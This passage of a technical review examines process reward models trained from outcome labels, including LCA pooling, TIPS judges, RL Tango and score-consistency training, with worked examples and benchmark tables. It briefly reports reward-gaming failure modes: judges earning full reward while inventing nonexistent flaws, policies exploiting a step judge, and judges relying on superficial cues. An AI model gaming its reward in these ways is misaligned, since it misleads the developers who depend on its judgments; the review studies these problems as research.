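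Gan and colleagues train the last value of g on outcomes and the earlier ones on step labels. They use 20% of the human labels in PRM800K and three outcome-labelled solutions for each step-labelled one. They first used a language model to remove outcome-labelled solutions whose answer and reasoning might disagree. They report average improvements of 5.6% in beam search and 2.1% in reinforcement learning over an established process reward model. Like the chained method, theirs uses step labels to determine what the outcome alone does not.

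### Blaming only the weakest step

A solution succeeds if all its steps are sound, and a single error can make it fail. This suggests using the highest error probability among the steps as the prediction of failure. Jia, Fang and colleagues develop this idea in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* as a case of multiple instance learning, a branch of machine learning for data in which groups are labeled but the items in them are not. In pathology, for example, the label on a slide may record that it contains an anomaly but not where. The group is called a bag, and its items are called instances. Under the standard assumption, a bag is positive if and only if at least one instance is positive.

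In this method, the bag is an episode and the instances are its prefixes, each running from the start through a given step. A prefix has label 1 if it contains an error, so the three prefixes of the pencil solution have labels 0, 0 and 1. The episode's label is the maximum of its prefix labels, so the standard assumption holds.

Jia and colleagues began by taking the maximum of the predicted probabilities, the most direct way to build this into training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on Math-Shepherd, using only the correctness of each final answer as the label. They then averaged the model's error probabilities at each relative position across 1,024 incorrect solutions from the same collection. The averages stayed near zero for all the early steps and rose sharply at the last one. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, the model's F1 improved at first and then collapsed as training continued.

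The model had collapsed into outcome prediction, judging only the end of the solution and giving no useful information about earlier steps. The last prefix contains the whole solution, so the model can predict the outcome from it alone. Taking the maximum also reinforces this behaviour. When a solution fails, training raises the predicted error probability of an early prefix only if that prefix has the highest value, and the last prefix, which contains the most evidence of error, will usually be higher. When a solution succeeds, an early false alarm does have the highest value, so training lowers it. Training therefore lowers the values of early prefixes much more often than it raises them. Models trained on Monte Carlo labels can develop a similar fault.

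### A softer maximum

Jia and colleagues replace the maximum with a weighted average that favours high error probabilities. Their method, learnable credit assignment (LCA), calculates

prediction = Σ w_t p_t, where w_t = e^(p_t/α) / Σ e^(p_j/α).

Here p_t is the error probability of the prefix that ends at step t. They call the formula softmax-weighted-sum pooling. The temperature α controls how strongly the weights favour the highest probabilities. As α approaches zero, the prediction approaches the highest p_t, and as α grows, it approaches the unweighted average of the p_t values.

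For the pencil solution at α = 1, the weights are 0.23, 0.26 and 0.51, and the prediction is 0.54. At α = 0.2, the weights are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.95, and the prediction is 0.87. For comparison, the average of the three scores is 0.4 and the maximum is 0.9. The weights also divide the blame among the three prefixes, so at α = 1 the two sound ones still get almost half of it.

A longer example shows why the softer formula discourages collapse. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the first error is in step three, so the correct labels are two zeros followed by eight ones. A collapsed model would instead give nine zeros and a single one at the end. The formulas turn these two sets of error probabilities into the following predictions of failure:

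| Error probabilities | Maximum | α = 0.2 | α = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two zeros, then eight ones | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Nine zeros, then a one | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Under the maximum, the collapsed model and the correct one both predict the failure perfectly, so training does not favor the correct labels. At α = 1, the collapsed model has a loss of 1.46 and the correct one 0.09, so training strongly favors flagging the early error. At α = 0.2, this effect is much weaker.

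However, nine zeros and a one are also the correct labels for a solution whose only error is in its last step. At α = 1, a model that judges such a solution perfectly still predicts failure with a probability of only 0.23. It can lower its loss by calling some of the sound prefixes erroneous, so a large α leads it to mark too many steps as wrong when the error comes late. A small α avoids this but brings the formula closer to the maximum and gives too little weight to early errors.

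During training, Jia and colleagues treat the weights as constants when they calculate how to adjust each probability. Otherwise, the calculation would include each probability's effect on the weights. In the pencil solution at α = 0.2, the failure would then push the probabilities of the two sound prefixes down and push the third prefix's probability up even harder. Those changes would be right in this example, but early in training the highest probability may be on the wrong prefix, and the model would become increasingly confident in its mistake. In a controlled comparison, holding the weights constant raised the average ProcessBench F1 from 62.5 to 64.3.

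### What the consistency theorem requires

Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, outcome labels are enough to learn correct prefix labels. The main condition, which they call the M-Assumption, concerns sound prefixes. There must be a constant M such that, for every set of sound prefixes that ever occur,

P(a failed episode containing one of them) ≤ M × P(a successful episode containing one of them).

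The first theorem assumes that sound work sometimes leads to success, that the number of steps has an upper limit, and that an episode fails exactly when it contains an error. Under these assumptions, for some sufficiently small α, the true prefix labels are the only minimiser of the expected loss, except on prefixes that occur with probability zero. A second theorem shows that if the loss of a sequence of models approaches this minimum, their predictions converge in probability to the true labels.

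The assumption is easy to violate, although Jia and colleagues call it mild. If the policy never solves a problem, every sound prefix of its attempts appears only in failures. The outcomes contain no evidence that those prefixes are sound, so the reward model has to generalise from other problems. Even on problems the policy sometimes solves, few prefixes recur word for word, so the reward model always has to generalise to some extent.

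The theorem also does not extend to every α. Suppose the ten-step solution with its error in the last step has a sound first step that is equally common in failed solutions like it and in successful ten-step solutions. At α = 1, raising the first step's error probability by 0.01 from the correct labels lowers the loss by about 0.0028 on each failed solution and raises it by 0.001 on each successful one, so mislabelling the sound step reduces the total loss. At α = 0.2, the same change increases the loss on both.

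Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also does not show that training will find the minimum. It describes the loss over an unlimited supply of episodes, but training uses a finite sample. Training also holds the weights constant, so its updates do not follow the exact gradient of that loss.

### How well the pooled models find errors

For their main experiments, Jia and colleagues trained on the 445,000 solutions in Math-Shepherd and discarded the step labels. They compared LCA with the log-ratio method of Yuan and colleagues and with four methods that use Monte Carlo estimates. One of these, PQM, learns to rank steps by value and needs an estimate of where the first error is. The F1 scores on ProcessBench were:

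| Model and method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, LCA | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 40.2 |
| 7B, PQM | 55.7 | 43.9 | 28.5 | 24.5 | 38.1 |
| 7B, log-ratio | 45.2 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 25.1 | 32.5 |
| 3B, LCA | 48.4 | 42.1 | 30.3 | 29.4 | 37.6 |
| 3B, PQM | 34.4 | 38.3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 30.2 |
| 3B, log-ratio | 54.8 | 34.1 | 22.2 | 12.4 | 30.9 |

LCA had the highest average with both models, but with the 7B model it scored below PQM on the two hardest subsets. On Omni-MATH, the 7B model located the first error in only 11.3% of the flawed solutions, although it accepted 84.6% of the sound ones.

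The researchers tried 20 values of α with the 7B model and chose α = 1 because it scored best on the MATH subset. Without that subset, LCA's average lead over PQM with the 7B model falls from 2.1 points to 1.0. The comparison is still reasonably fair, because they also used the MATH subset to set the thresholds for PQM and the log-ratio method. The 3B result is stronger evidence because they did not choose α again for that model, and LCA still leads the log-ratio method by about six points on the other three subsets.

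One ProcessBench solution counts the ways to seat delegates from three countries. Its third step multiplies 6 by 518,400 and gets 3,104,400 instead of 3,110,400. LCA gave the four prefixes error probabilities of 0.14, 0.07, 0.99 and 0.99, correctly placing the first error at the third step.

LCA was also slightly better at choosing among solutions. With 8, 32 or 64 solutions from each of three policies, it chose a correct answer to 55.2% of MATH-500 problems on average, compared with 54.2% for *SCAN*'s method and 50.2% for a majority vote.

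Two other methods that need only outcome labels have higher ProcessBench scores, but Jia and colleagues did not compare LCA with either. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the same 7B model and collection of solutions and reported an average F1 of 53.0. Its method labels every step with the solution's outcome. To allow for uncertainty, the model predicts three probabilities for each step, "right", "wrong" and a neutral "buffer", which add up to 1. The buffer probability sometimes counts towards whichever label the step received.

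Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "right", 0.1 to "wrong" and 0.4 to the buffer for the correct calculation of 180. The copied label is "wrong", so the loss would normally be 2.30. When the buffer counts, its 0.4 is added to the 0.1 for "wrong", and the loss falls to 0.69. If the buffer always counted, the model could put all its probability there and learn nothing, so Sun and colleagues include it at random, with a probability equal to the buffer's own value. They also leave it out at the last step and give that step extra weight. In tests on a fifth of the data, tripling the weight of the last step raised the average F1 from 34.3 to 49.1.

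That result shows that extra attention to the end of a solution need not cause collapse if the earlier steps keep their own labels. The scores varied erratically with the amount of data, with 49.1 for 20% of it, 41.7 for 40% and 53.0 for all of it, but even the lowest of the five results was above LCA's 40.2.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports a score of 44.9 for a reward model trained on outcome labels for mathematics. The model judges a step by the change in reward since the end of the previous step. It is built on Llama-3.1-8B, so the comparison with LCA is less direct. The same method scored 23.7 with a model trained on a different dataset.

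### When the outcome and the steps disagree

LCA assumes that a solution with a right answer has sound reasoning at every step, which is not always true. To see how well the method works when this assumption holds, Jia and colleagues used 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, half of them with errors. They labelled each solution by whether people had marked any error in it, then discarded the positions of the errors. With Qwen3-4B and α = 0.2, LCA reached an average F1 of 64.3, close to that of a model trained on all the step labels. The main experiments used a different model and different data, so the gap between 64.3 and 40.2 does not show how much using final answers lowers F1.

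They then replaced 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the correct solutions with erroneous ones still labelled "correct", and F1 was 62.4, 62.4, 62.8 and 62.0 respectively. This loss of about two points is small, considering that Yeadon and colleagues found a false step in 15.6% of physics solutions with right answers. Real errors may do more harm than these artificial ones, because errors that leave the answer intact probably resemble one another, and a model can learn to accept that kind of error.

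Recovered mistakes break the assumption too, because a prefix can contain an error that a later step removes. Jia and colleagues suggest deleting retracted work from each prefix before scoring it. For example, after the policy puts the bowl back, the prefix would no longer contain it. They offer this as a conceptual extension and do not test it.

The method also worked outside mathematics. On reasoning from 14 subjects, including law and psychology, LCA scored an F1 of 46.0, compared with 49.5 for a model trained on every step label. The solution labels again recorded whether a solution contained a marked error rather than whether its answer was right.

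The best α depends on the dataset. It was 0.03 in that experiment, 0.2 on PRM800K and 1 on Math-Shepherd. A developer cannot tell from outcomes alone which value gives the best step verdicts, so using LCA requires a small set of hand-labelled steps to choose α, although not to train the model. The four-cell check produces such a set, but the developer should set aside some of its episodes for the final test.

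The researchers acknowledge that LCA, even with a well-chosen α, trails models trained on human step labels. On ProcessBench, the 7B model that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K averaged 56.5, compared with 40.2 for LCA. Generative judges, the kind that Fan, Cong and colleagues train from outcomes, score much higher.

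## Rewarding only the final verdict of a judge that checks each step

LCA and the other pooling methods need a fixed formula to combine step scores, but a generative reward model can reason in text to predict the outcome. Fan, Cong and colleagues train such a model using TIPS (thinking-induced process supervision). The model reasons about a solution, labels every step and predicts whether the final answer is right, but training rewards only the prediction.

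### One reward for the whole response

The prompt contains a problem and a solution in numbered paragraphs. It instructs the model to think through the solution, find where the reasoning first becomes invalid, and then give each paragraph a label of 1 or 0. A paragraph that relies on an earlier mistake also gets 0. Last comes a label for the final answer, and the reward is

r = 1 if the predicted outcome matches the true one, and 0 otherwise.

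GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token of the response, including the reasoning and the step labels. Fan, Cong and colleagues subtract the group mean but do not divide by the standard deviation.

Take the pencil solution, which correctly calculates 180 and then subtracts 30 to get 140. Suppose the model judges it four times:

| Judgment | Step labels | Predicted answer | Reward | Advantage |
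|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: finds the bad subtraction | 1, 1, 0 | wrong | 1 | +0.5 |
| B: miscalculates 12 × 15 and blames step two | 1, 0, 0 | wrong | 1 | +0.5 |
| C: accepts every step | 1, 1, 1 | right | 0 | −0.5 |
| D: finds the bad subtraction but accepts the answer | 1, 1, 0 | right | 0 | −0.5 |

Training raises the probability of B's mistaken labels as much as that of A's correct ones, and lowers the probability of D's correct labels. The reward doesn't depend on whether the step labels are right, or even on whether they agree with the predicted outcome.

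The labels can improve anyway because careful checking leads to the right prediction more often than skimming does. Suppose the model checks carefully half the time and skims the other half, and its predictions are correct 90% of the time when it checks carefully and 60% when it skims. The mean reward is 0.75, so careful checking has an average advantage of +0.15 and skimming has −0.15. Training makes careful checking more common, and the step labels improve with it because the model writes them after its reasoning. The model predicts the outcome after writing the step labels, so it can also use them to make the prediction.

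Training favours careful checking here only because careful checking predicts the outcome correctly 90% of the time, compared with 60% for skimming. This gap can easily be small, because even a blind guess between two outcomes is right half the time.

When an episode fails, this reward doesn't push the judge towards calling a sound step bad, as consistency feedback does. A judge of the fridge episode can call the cleaning step good, call the last two steps bad, predict failure and earn the full reward. It can also mark the bowl mistake as bad and still predict success.

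Solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning are more troublesome. A judge that finds the flaw will often predict that the answer is wrong, and so earn nothing. Among the ProcessBench solutions with right answers, Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The harder the training problems, the more often this reward may penalise a judge for finding a real error.

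### How much the reasoning must contain

Fan, Cong and colleagues support the method with a bound from information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty about an event with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A fair coin has 1 bit of uncertainty and an event with a probability of 10% has 0.47.

Let R be the model's internal state when it has read the solution but not yet reasoned about it. Let Z be the written reasoning, Y the true step labels and D the true outcome. Before reasoning, the uncertainty about the outcome is H(D | R), which Fan, Cong and colleagues call the verification difficulty. The model then predicts the outcome from R and Z with an error rate of e. By Fano's inequality, a two-way prediction with that error rate leaves at most H(e) bits of uncertainty about the outcome. The reasoning must have supplied the rest:

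information in Z about the outcome ≥ H(D | R) − H(e).

Some of this information may have nothing to do with the steps. If someone knew R and every true step label, the uncertainty left about the outcome would be H(D | Y, R), and the reasoning cannot hold more step-independent information about the outcome than that. Subtracting it gives

information in Z about the steps ≥ H(D | R) − H(e) − H(D | Y, R).

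In words, the bound is the verification difficulty, minus the outcome error, minus the uncertainty left once the steps are known.

Suppose the difficulty is 0.9 bits, the judge predicts the wrong outcome 10% of the time, and 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome remain once the steps are known. The reasoning must then contain at least 0.9 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.33 bits about the steps. The bound rises to 0.51 bits at a 5% error rate and falls to 0.08 at 20%. If the outcome depends more on things other than the steps, so that 0.5 bits remain, the bound at 10% error is −0.07 bits. This adds no constraint, because information is never negative.

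The bound concerns the information in the judge's reasoning. The printed labels do not appear in the bound, so a judge could find the error in step three, print a 0 for step two instead, and still satisfy it.

The bound also does not guarantee that the reasoning locates an error. It cannot exceed one bit, because the outcome has only two values. Finding the first error in a ten-step solution, or establishing that there is none, means choosing among 11 possibilities, which takes about 3.5 bits if they are equally likely. If an answer is right exactly when every step is right, reasoning that says only "wrong" conveys that at least one step is bad. That is enough to meet the bound, so a judge that had collapsed into outcome prediction could satisfy it.

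The first term is also hard to interpret, because entropy doesn't measure how much computation it takes to work something out. The text of a mathematical solution determines whether its answer is right, so if the model's internal state preserves that text, H(D | R) is zero however difficult the checking is. Fan, Cong and colleagues assume that it is above zero, arguing that a single pass through the network is not enough for a nontrivial check. That limit on what the model can compute is plausible, but it doesn't imply that the entropy is above zero.

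The bound is more useful as a guide to when the method should fail. The reasoning need not track the steps if the model can tell the outcome without it, if training doesn't reduce outcome errors, or if the outcome depends on more than the steps. Fan, Cong and colleagues add that a weak model may be unable to put its checks into words, a fourth condition that the formula does not cover.

### Results on mathematical solutions

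Fan, Cong and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-4B, one that writes long reasoning ("Thinking") and one that follows instructions more directly ("Instruct"). Each saw 3,200 solutions to MATH problems once, labelled only by outcome. They also retrained two earlier methods on the Instruct model: ImplicitPRM, which is the log-ratio method of Yuan and colleagues, and SCAN, which uses Monte Carlo labels. The F1 scores on ProcessBench were:

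| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking, untrained | 52.1 | 70.1 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| Thinking, TIPS | 89.5 | 87.7 | 83.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Instruct, untrained | 64.8 | 68.7 | 63.6 | 58.1 | 63.8 |
| Instruct, TIPS | 84.6 | 82.6 | 74.5 | 69.0 | 77.7 |
| ImplicitPRM, 197,000 solutions | 56.8 | 44.8 | 30.3 | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| SCAN | 81.3 | 68.7 | 52.0 | 45.0 | 61.7 |

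The trained Thinking model also outscored two much larger models that Fan, Cong and colleagues prompted to judge steps, GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4) and Claude-4.7-Opus (79.3), but it did not outscore o1-mini (87.9). F1 also rose for models from the DeepSeek, Llama and SmolLM families.

The lead over ImplicitPRM is striking because ImplicitPRM used about 60 times as many solutions. With the same 3,200, it scored only 26.7. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because ImplicitPRM and SCAN score steps without writing any reasoning. The untrained Instruct model, which writes out its reasoning, already beat both.

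Comparing each model before and after training is cleaner, but the Thinking model's starting score looks too low. This model solves 80.0% of the problems in AIME 2026, a hard mathematics competition, yet it scored only 52.1 when checking solutions to grade-school problems. Something other than mathematical ability probably held it back, such as the output format or the labelling convention. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used a different prompt with the older Qwen3-4B and measured an F1 of 74.3 before training. Part of the 24.9-point gain may therefore come from learning to report errors in the expected form.

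Training improved best-of-N selection much less, a task that doesn't require locating the exact error. Given eight solutions per problem, the Thinking model chose a correct answer 72.8% of the time across five benchmarks before training and 73.3% after. The Instruct model went from 71.6% to 72.8%. A majority vote reached 67.8%, and 78.1% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the eight.

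*LeanPRM*, by contrast, uses a reward that checks the step labels. Its judge writes reasoning, step labels and a verdict, much as in TIPS, but 70% of the reward depends on the labels and 30% on the verdict. A verdict that contradicts the judge's own labels earns nothing. For the pencil solution, judgment A would earn 1 and B would earn 0.65, whereas TIPS rewards them equally. Trained this way on human labels from PRM800K, Qwen3-4B improved from 74.3 to 83.0 on ProcessBench. The Thinking model trained with TIPS scored 85.2 without step labels, although it is a newer model and the prompts differ. In mathematics, at least, a judge trained on outcome labels does not seem to do much worse than one trained on step labels.

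### Results on agent tasks

For agents, Fan, Cong and colleagues trained on 2,905 episodes from the four sources that make up AgentProcessBench, after removing episodes whose task descriptions nearly matched those in the benchmark. First-error accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | HotpotQA | GAIA | BFCL | τ²-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 57.2 → 58.0 | 35.6 → 38.0 | 34.8 → 35.6 | 42.4 → 48.4 | 42.5 → 45.0 |
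| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 60.4 → 61.2 | 33.6 → 41.2 | 37.2 → 43.6 | 43.6 → 50.4 | 43.7 → 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B Thinking | 56.8 → 53.6 | 31.6 → 48.8 | 30.8 → 32.4 | 46.8 → 49.2 | 41.5 → 46.0 |

The average gains range from 2.5 to 5.4 points. Each source has 250 episodes, so the 8B model's 3.2-point drop on HotpotQA is eight episodes, and a 0.8-point gain is two. GAIA accounts for 43 of the 8B model's net gain of 45 episodes.

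The size of these gains depends on which baseline is right. When Fan, Chen and colleagues introduced the benchmark, they measured 46.0% for the untrained 8B model and 44.4% for each of the two untrained 4B models. Compared with those baselines, the scores that Fan, Cong and colleagues report after training with TIPS are unchanged for the 8B model, 0.6 points higher for the 4B Instruct model and 4.7 points higher for the 4B Thinking model. Only the last gain is clearly larger than the difference between two measurements of the same untrained model.

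The bound suggests that gains should be smaller in agent tasks, because the outcome is less closely coupled to the steps. Fan, Cong and colleagues point out that an agent can fail because it never took a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, even when no observed step is clearly wrong. A judge can then predict the failure correctly without learning which step to blame.

Step labels may still be worth collecting here. Fan, Chen and colleagues used GRPO to train a judge on 800 of the benchmark's labelled episodes, with step accuracy as the reward. Step accuracy on the other 200 episodes rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. Step accuracy is an easier measure than first-error accuracy, and the benchmark has five episodes for each task, so the same tasks may appear in both sets. But a gain of 19 points suggests that the judge had much to learn from step labels.

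### Written reasoning and problem-solving ability

To test whether the written reasoning matters, Fan, Cong and colleagues trained the Instruct model while prompting it only for labels. Its F1 rose by 0.7 points from 47.5, compared with a rise of 13.9 points when the model reasoned first.

The method evidently needs written reasoning, but the experiment does not establish why. Without reasoning, the model gave almost the same output every time (entropy of 0.002, compared with 0.31 with reasoning), so GRPO had almost nothing to reinforce. Accuracy at predicting outcomes fell by 5.6 points without reasoning and rose by 17.6 with it. Because the label-only model did not get better at predicting outcomes, the experiment could not show whether better predictions would have improved its step labels.

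Another possible explanation for the F1 gains is that training makes the model better at mathematics. Fan, Cong and colleagues trained the same Instruct model to solve problems, rewarding right answers, and its ProcessBench score fell from 63.8 to 62.8. Its problem-solving hardly improved either. Its score on AIME 2026 rose from 53.3% to 55.8%, about three more successes in 120 attempts, and its score on another competition, HMMT, fell.

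Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran a more demanding version of this control. They trained Qwen3-4B on 19,200 problems. Its accuracy on similar problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its ProcessBench score fell from 74.3 to 71.2, so learning to solve problems did not by itself teach the model to find errors in someone else's solution.

TIPS had the opposite effect on the Instruct model, raising its F1 by 13.9 points while its AIME accuracy stayed at 53.3%. Neither control separates learning to find errors from learning to report them in the required format. Training the judge with randomly assigned outcomes would help separate the two, because the judge could still learn the format but would get no more reward for careful checking than for guessing.

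### When step accuracy falls

Outcome accuracy and step accuracy usually rose together during training, but for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, outcome accuracy kept rising while step accuracy, measured by ProcessBench F1, peaked early and then fell. A version of the same model first trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved on both measures, then levelled off.

Fan, Cong and colleagues suspect that the weaker model learned to recognise that a solution was wrong without working out where, so its step labels became incomplete or poorly grounded. This resembles the collapse into outcome prediction that Jia and colleagues found. A developer who tracked only outcome accuracy would have seen no reason to stop training.

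They recommend starting with a model that already reasons well step by step. They also propose stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and responses begin to get shorter, a rule that needs no step labels. Shorter responses can mean that the model has stopped checking individual steps. The rule reduced the damage in their experiments, but it lets training continue past the best point if outcome accuracy is still rising when step accuracy peaks, as it was for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Responses may also get shorter for harmless reasons, such as less repetition.

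### Whether the explanations are right

A judge can find the step that contains an error but explain the error incorrectly. Fan, Cong and colleagues had two annotators with doctoral-level training examine the trained Instruct model's judgments of 60 ProcessBench solutions, 15 from each subset. The model located the first error in 47 solutions, and its explanation was also correct in 38 of those, or 63% of all 60. With only 60 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 75%. The annotators did not examine the untrained model for comparison.

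The nine explanations that failed despite a correct location fit a weakness that Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They trained a model to list the problems in a mathematical proof and score the proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and they rewarded the model for matching an expert's score. They point out that such a model can earn the full reward on a flawed proof while inventing problems that do not exist.

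They added a second model to check whether the listed problems are real and justify the score. They multiplied the original reward by this model's rating, so an invented problem now lowers the judge's reward even when the score is right. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the judge scored proofs as accurately as before. The second model produced these ratings itself, so some of the increase may reflect its biases. Training it also required experts to rate the judge's analyses.

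Outside mathematics, training on the final verdict alone can make explanations worse. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to choose the better of two responses, then measured what share of the reasons given by people also appeared among the judge's reasons. That share fell from 0.25 to 0.21 when they rewarded only the choice, but rose to 0.37 when the reward also depended on giving the right reasons. Both judges earned nearly the same reward for their choices during training. On creative writing, rewarding only the choice lowered the share from 0.24 to 0.17.

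When the judge was trained on choices alone, the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other grew from 18% to 62%. Surface features predict a preference between two responses better than they predict the correctness of a long calculation, so careful checking helps the judge less with preferences. The bound would be small or empty in such a case. An agent judge's step labels could deteriorate in the same way if superficial signs, such as an agent's apology, were enough to predict failure.

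### Training the policy and the judge together

The reward in TIPS has a close predecessor in *RL Tango* (Zha et al., 2025), which trains a policy and a step-checking judge in alternation, updating the judge once for every three policy updates. The judge labels each step and gives a final verdict. It receives a reward of 1 if the final verdict is right, plus up to 0.8 for following the format, which includes assessing every step. It receives no reward for labeling the steps correctly.

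At first the policy's solutions were mostly wrong, and the judge quickly learned to answer "incorrect" every time. To prevent this, Zha and colleagues weight each judgment by the inverse square root of how common the solution's outcome is. If 90 solutions are wrong and 10 are right, a judgment of a right solution counts three times as much as a judgment of a wrong one. The wrong solutions together then have three times as much influence as the right ones, instead of nine times.

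The finished judge, built on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 43.9 on ProcessBench. That is far below the TIPS models, but the judge started from a much weaker model. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.6 when prompted, about 11 points below the judge. That gap is close to the 13.9 points that the Instruct model gained from TIPS.

Zha and colleagues also tested step accuracy on an artificial task with known step labels, in which the policy joins the last letters of the words in a list. The judge's step F1 rose during training, although its reward depended only on the final verdict and the format. When they froze the policy, the judge soon stopped improving, which suggests that it benefits when the solutions it checks keep changing. The task is ideal for outcome training, since a single wrong letter makes the final answer wrong and the steps fully determine the outcome.

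The judge's step labels also help train the policy. Each step of a K-step solution earns 1/K or −1/K, depending on its label, and Zha and colleagues combine this with the reward for a right answer. They reduce the weight of the step rewards from 0.1 to 0.001 during training to give the policy less chance to exploit the judge. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks reached 46.1%, compared with 37.0% for GRPO with outcome rewards alone. In the letter task, a policy that learned from a frozen judge ended up worse than one that learned from outcomes alone, because the frozen judge's inaccurate step labels misled it early on.

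Zhang, Ma and colleagues (*STRIDE*, 2026) keep a judge trained on outcomes but use its written comments instead of turning its step labels into rewards, which they consider hard to align with the true outcome. When a solution fails and the judge correctly predicts the failure, the policy tries again from each step up to and including the first one the judge marked wrong, with the judge's comments in its prompt. Only the final answers of these new attempts earn a reward. If a mistaken comment makes every new attempt fail, they all score zero and GRPO leaves the policy unchanged, whereas a mistaken step label in *RL Tango* would change the reward.

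## When no checker can supply the outcome

A test suite can check whether a program works, but there is no comparable test for whether an essay is persuasive or advice is tactful. For such tasks, a developer needs another source of judgment that the finer-grained judgments have to agree with. Researchers have used human preferences between whole responses, a second model's assessments, and the reward model's own repeated votes.

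| Anchor | What has to agree | Errors that the anchor does not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | Scores of partial responses with the preference between whole ones | Weak passages in preferred responses, good passages in rejected ones |
| A second model | A judge's reasoning or criteria with the second model's assessment | Errors that the second model also makes |
| The reward model's own votes | Repeated verdicts on the same input | Errors that most votes share |

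The table lists the anchors from strongest to weakest. A human preference comes from outside the model, although judges often agree with it while giving flawed critiques. A second model may have learned from similar text and have the same blind spots. Votes add no outside information, so taking more of them doesn't correct a reward model that is confidently wrong.

### Ranking partial responses like whole ones

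Search methods such as beam search need scores for partial responses, but most reward models are trained only on complete ones. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between assistant replies. The models scored the preferred reply higher only 57% of the time when given the first five tokens of each reply, and 60% when given the first 50.

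The researchers want a property they call score consistency: if response A scores at least as high as response B, every opening of A must score at least as high as the equally long opening of B. To train for it, they cut both responses in a preference pair after the same random number of tokens and minimise

loss = −log σ(score of preferred opening − score of rejected opening),

where σ is the logistic function. If the preferred opening scores 1.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the loss is 0.47. With the scores reversed, it is 0.97.

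This loss applies the preference between two full replies to their openings, wherever they are cut off. Suppose a user asks how to remove a stain. The preferred reply begins with small talk and then gives a sound method, while the rejected one begins with clear instructions and then recommends mixing bleach with ammonia. If the replies are cut off early, training raises the score of the small talk above that of the clear instructions.

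Xie and colleagues prove that a score-consistent reward model can guide a search to the response it scores highest. But strict score consistency is almost impossible to combine with informative scores. Suppose the best and worst of three responses share their first ten tokens. The middle response's first ten tokens must score no higher than the best one's and no lower than the worst one's. Since those are identical, all three openings must tie. Nearly any opening can lead to both an excellent and a terrible response, so nearly all openings would have to tie. A search would then have no basis for choosing among them, and the proof does not deal with ties.

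The preference is also a poor label for short openings. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, used in place of human judges, favoured the opening of the preferred reply less than 45% of the time after five tokens and less than 65% after 50. Ties count as disagreements, which may explain why the five-token rate is below half.

Training on score consistency alone made the reward model worse. GPT-4 compared guided responses with the policy's unguided ones across two policies and six search settings. The newly trained reward model led to a lower win-or-tie rate than the original in 11 of the 12 comparisons. One guided recipe for scrambled eggs became repetitive and ended "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve." When the search added 30 tokens at a time, the win-or-tie rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 66.0% to 62.0%. The rate also fell, from 70.3% to 66.0%, when the reward model was used only to choose among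 64 complete responses, so the training had made the model worse at scoring complete responses too.

In response, Xie and colleagues added a filter that scores both openings with a second reward model, trained on complete responses, and skips the pair in training if the rejected opening scores higher. In the stain example, the filter would probably remove the early cut and keep a cut made after the bleach advice. With the filter, the win-or-tie rate in the 30-token search rose to 70.3%, and the new reward model beat the original in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

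The filter also gives more weight to pairs on which the second model is confident. It converts the gap between the two scores into a probability and weights each pair by the inverse of that probability's entropy. A gap of 2 counts 1.9 times as much as a gap of 0.1, and a gap of 5 counts 17 times as much. The second model's confident mistakes therefore do the most damage. Even after the full training, the reward models ranked 50-token openings in line with the preference only about 65% of the time.

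### Tying neighbouring scores together

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, compare openings within a single response. They interpret the score of an opening as the probability that the finished response will be good. If P is the probability that the policy writes a particular next token, then

score now = P × (score after that token) + (1 − P) × (average score after the other tokens).

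Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the scores before and after a token with probability P can differ by at most 1 − P. A token with a probability of 0.95 can change the score by at most 0.05, while one with a probability of 0.1 can change it by up to 0.9.

The equation holds for promise but not for validity. Suppose a policy almost always writes 140 after "180 − 30 =". Promise was already low before it wrote the number, so the promise scores before and after that token should be close. But the working was valid until the wrong number appeared, so a judge of validity should change its verdict sharply there.

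The training loss gives every opening the label of the whole response, preferred or rejected, and weights each label by

weight = P × (probability of that label according to the neighbouring opening's score).

Two openings in the rejected stain reply, one ending during the clear instructions and the other after the bleach advice, might each be next to a token with P = 0.9. If the probability of "rejected" based on the neighbouring score is 0.2 for the first opening and 0.8 for the second, the weights are 0.18 and 0.72. Training then pushes the later score down four times as hard, which partly protects the score of the good beginning. But this protection depends on the model's existing scores, so it can also preserve their mistakes. This loss makes up 10% of the total, and the usual preference loss on complete responses makes up the rest.

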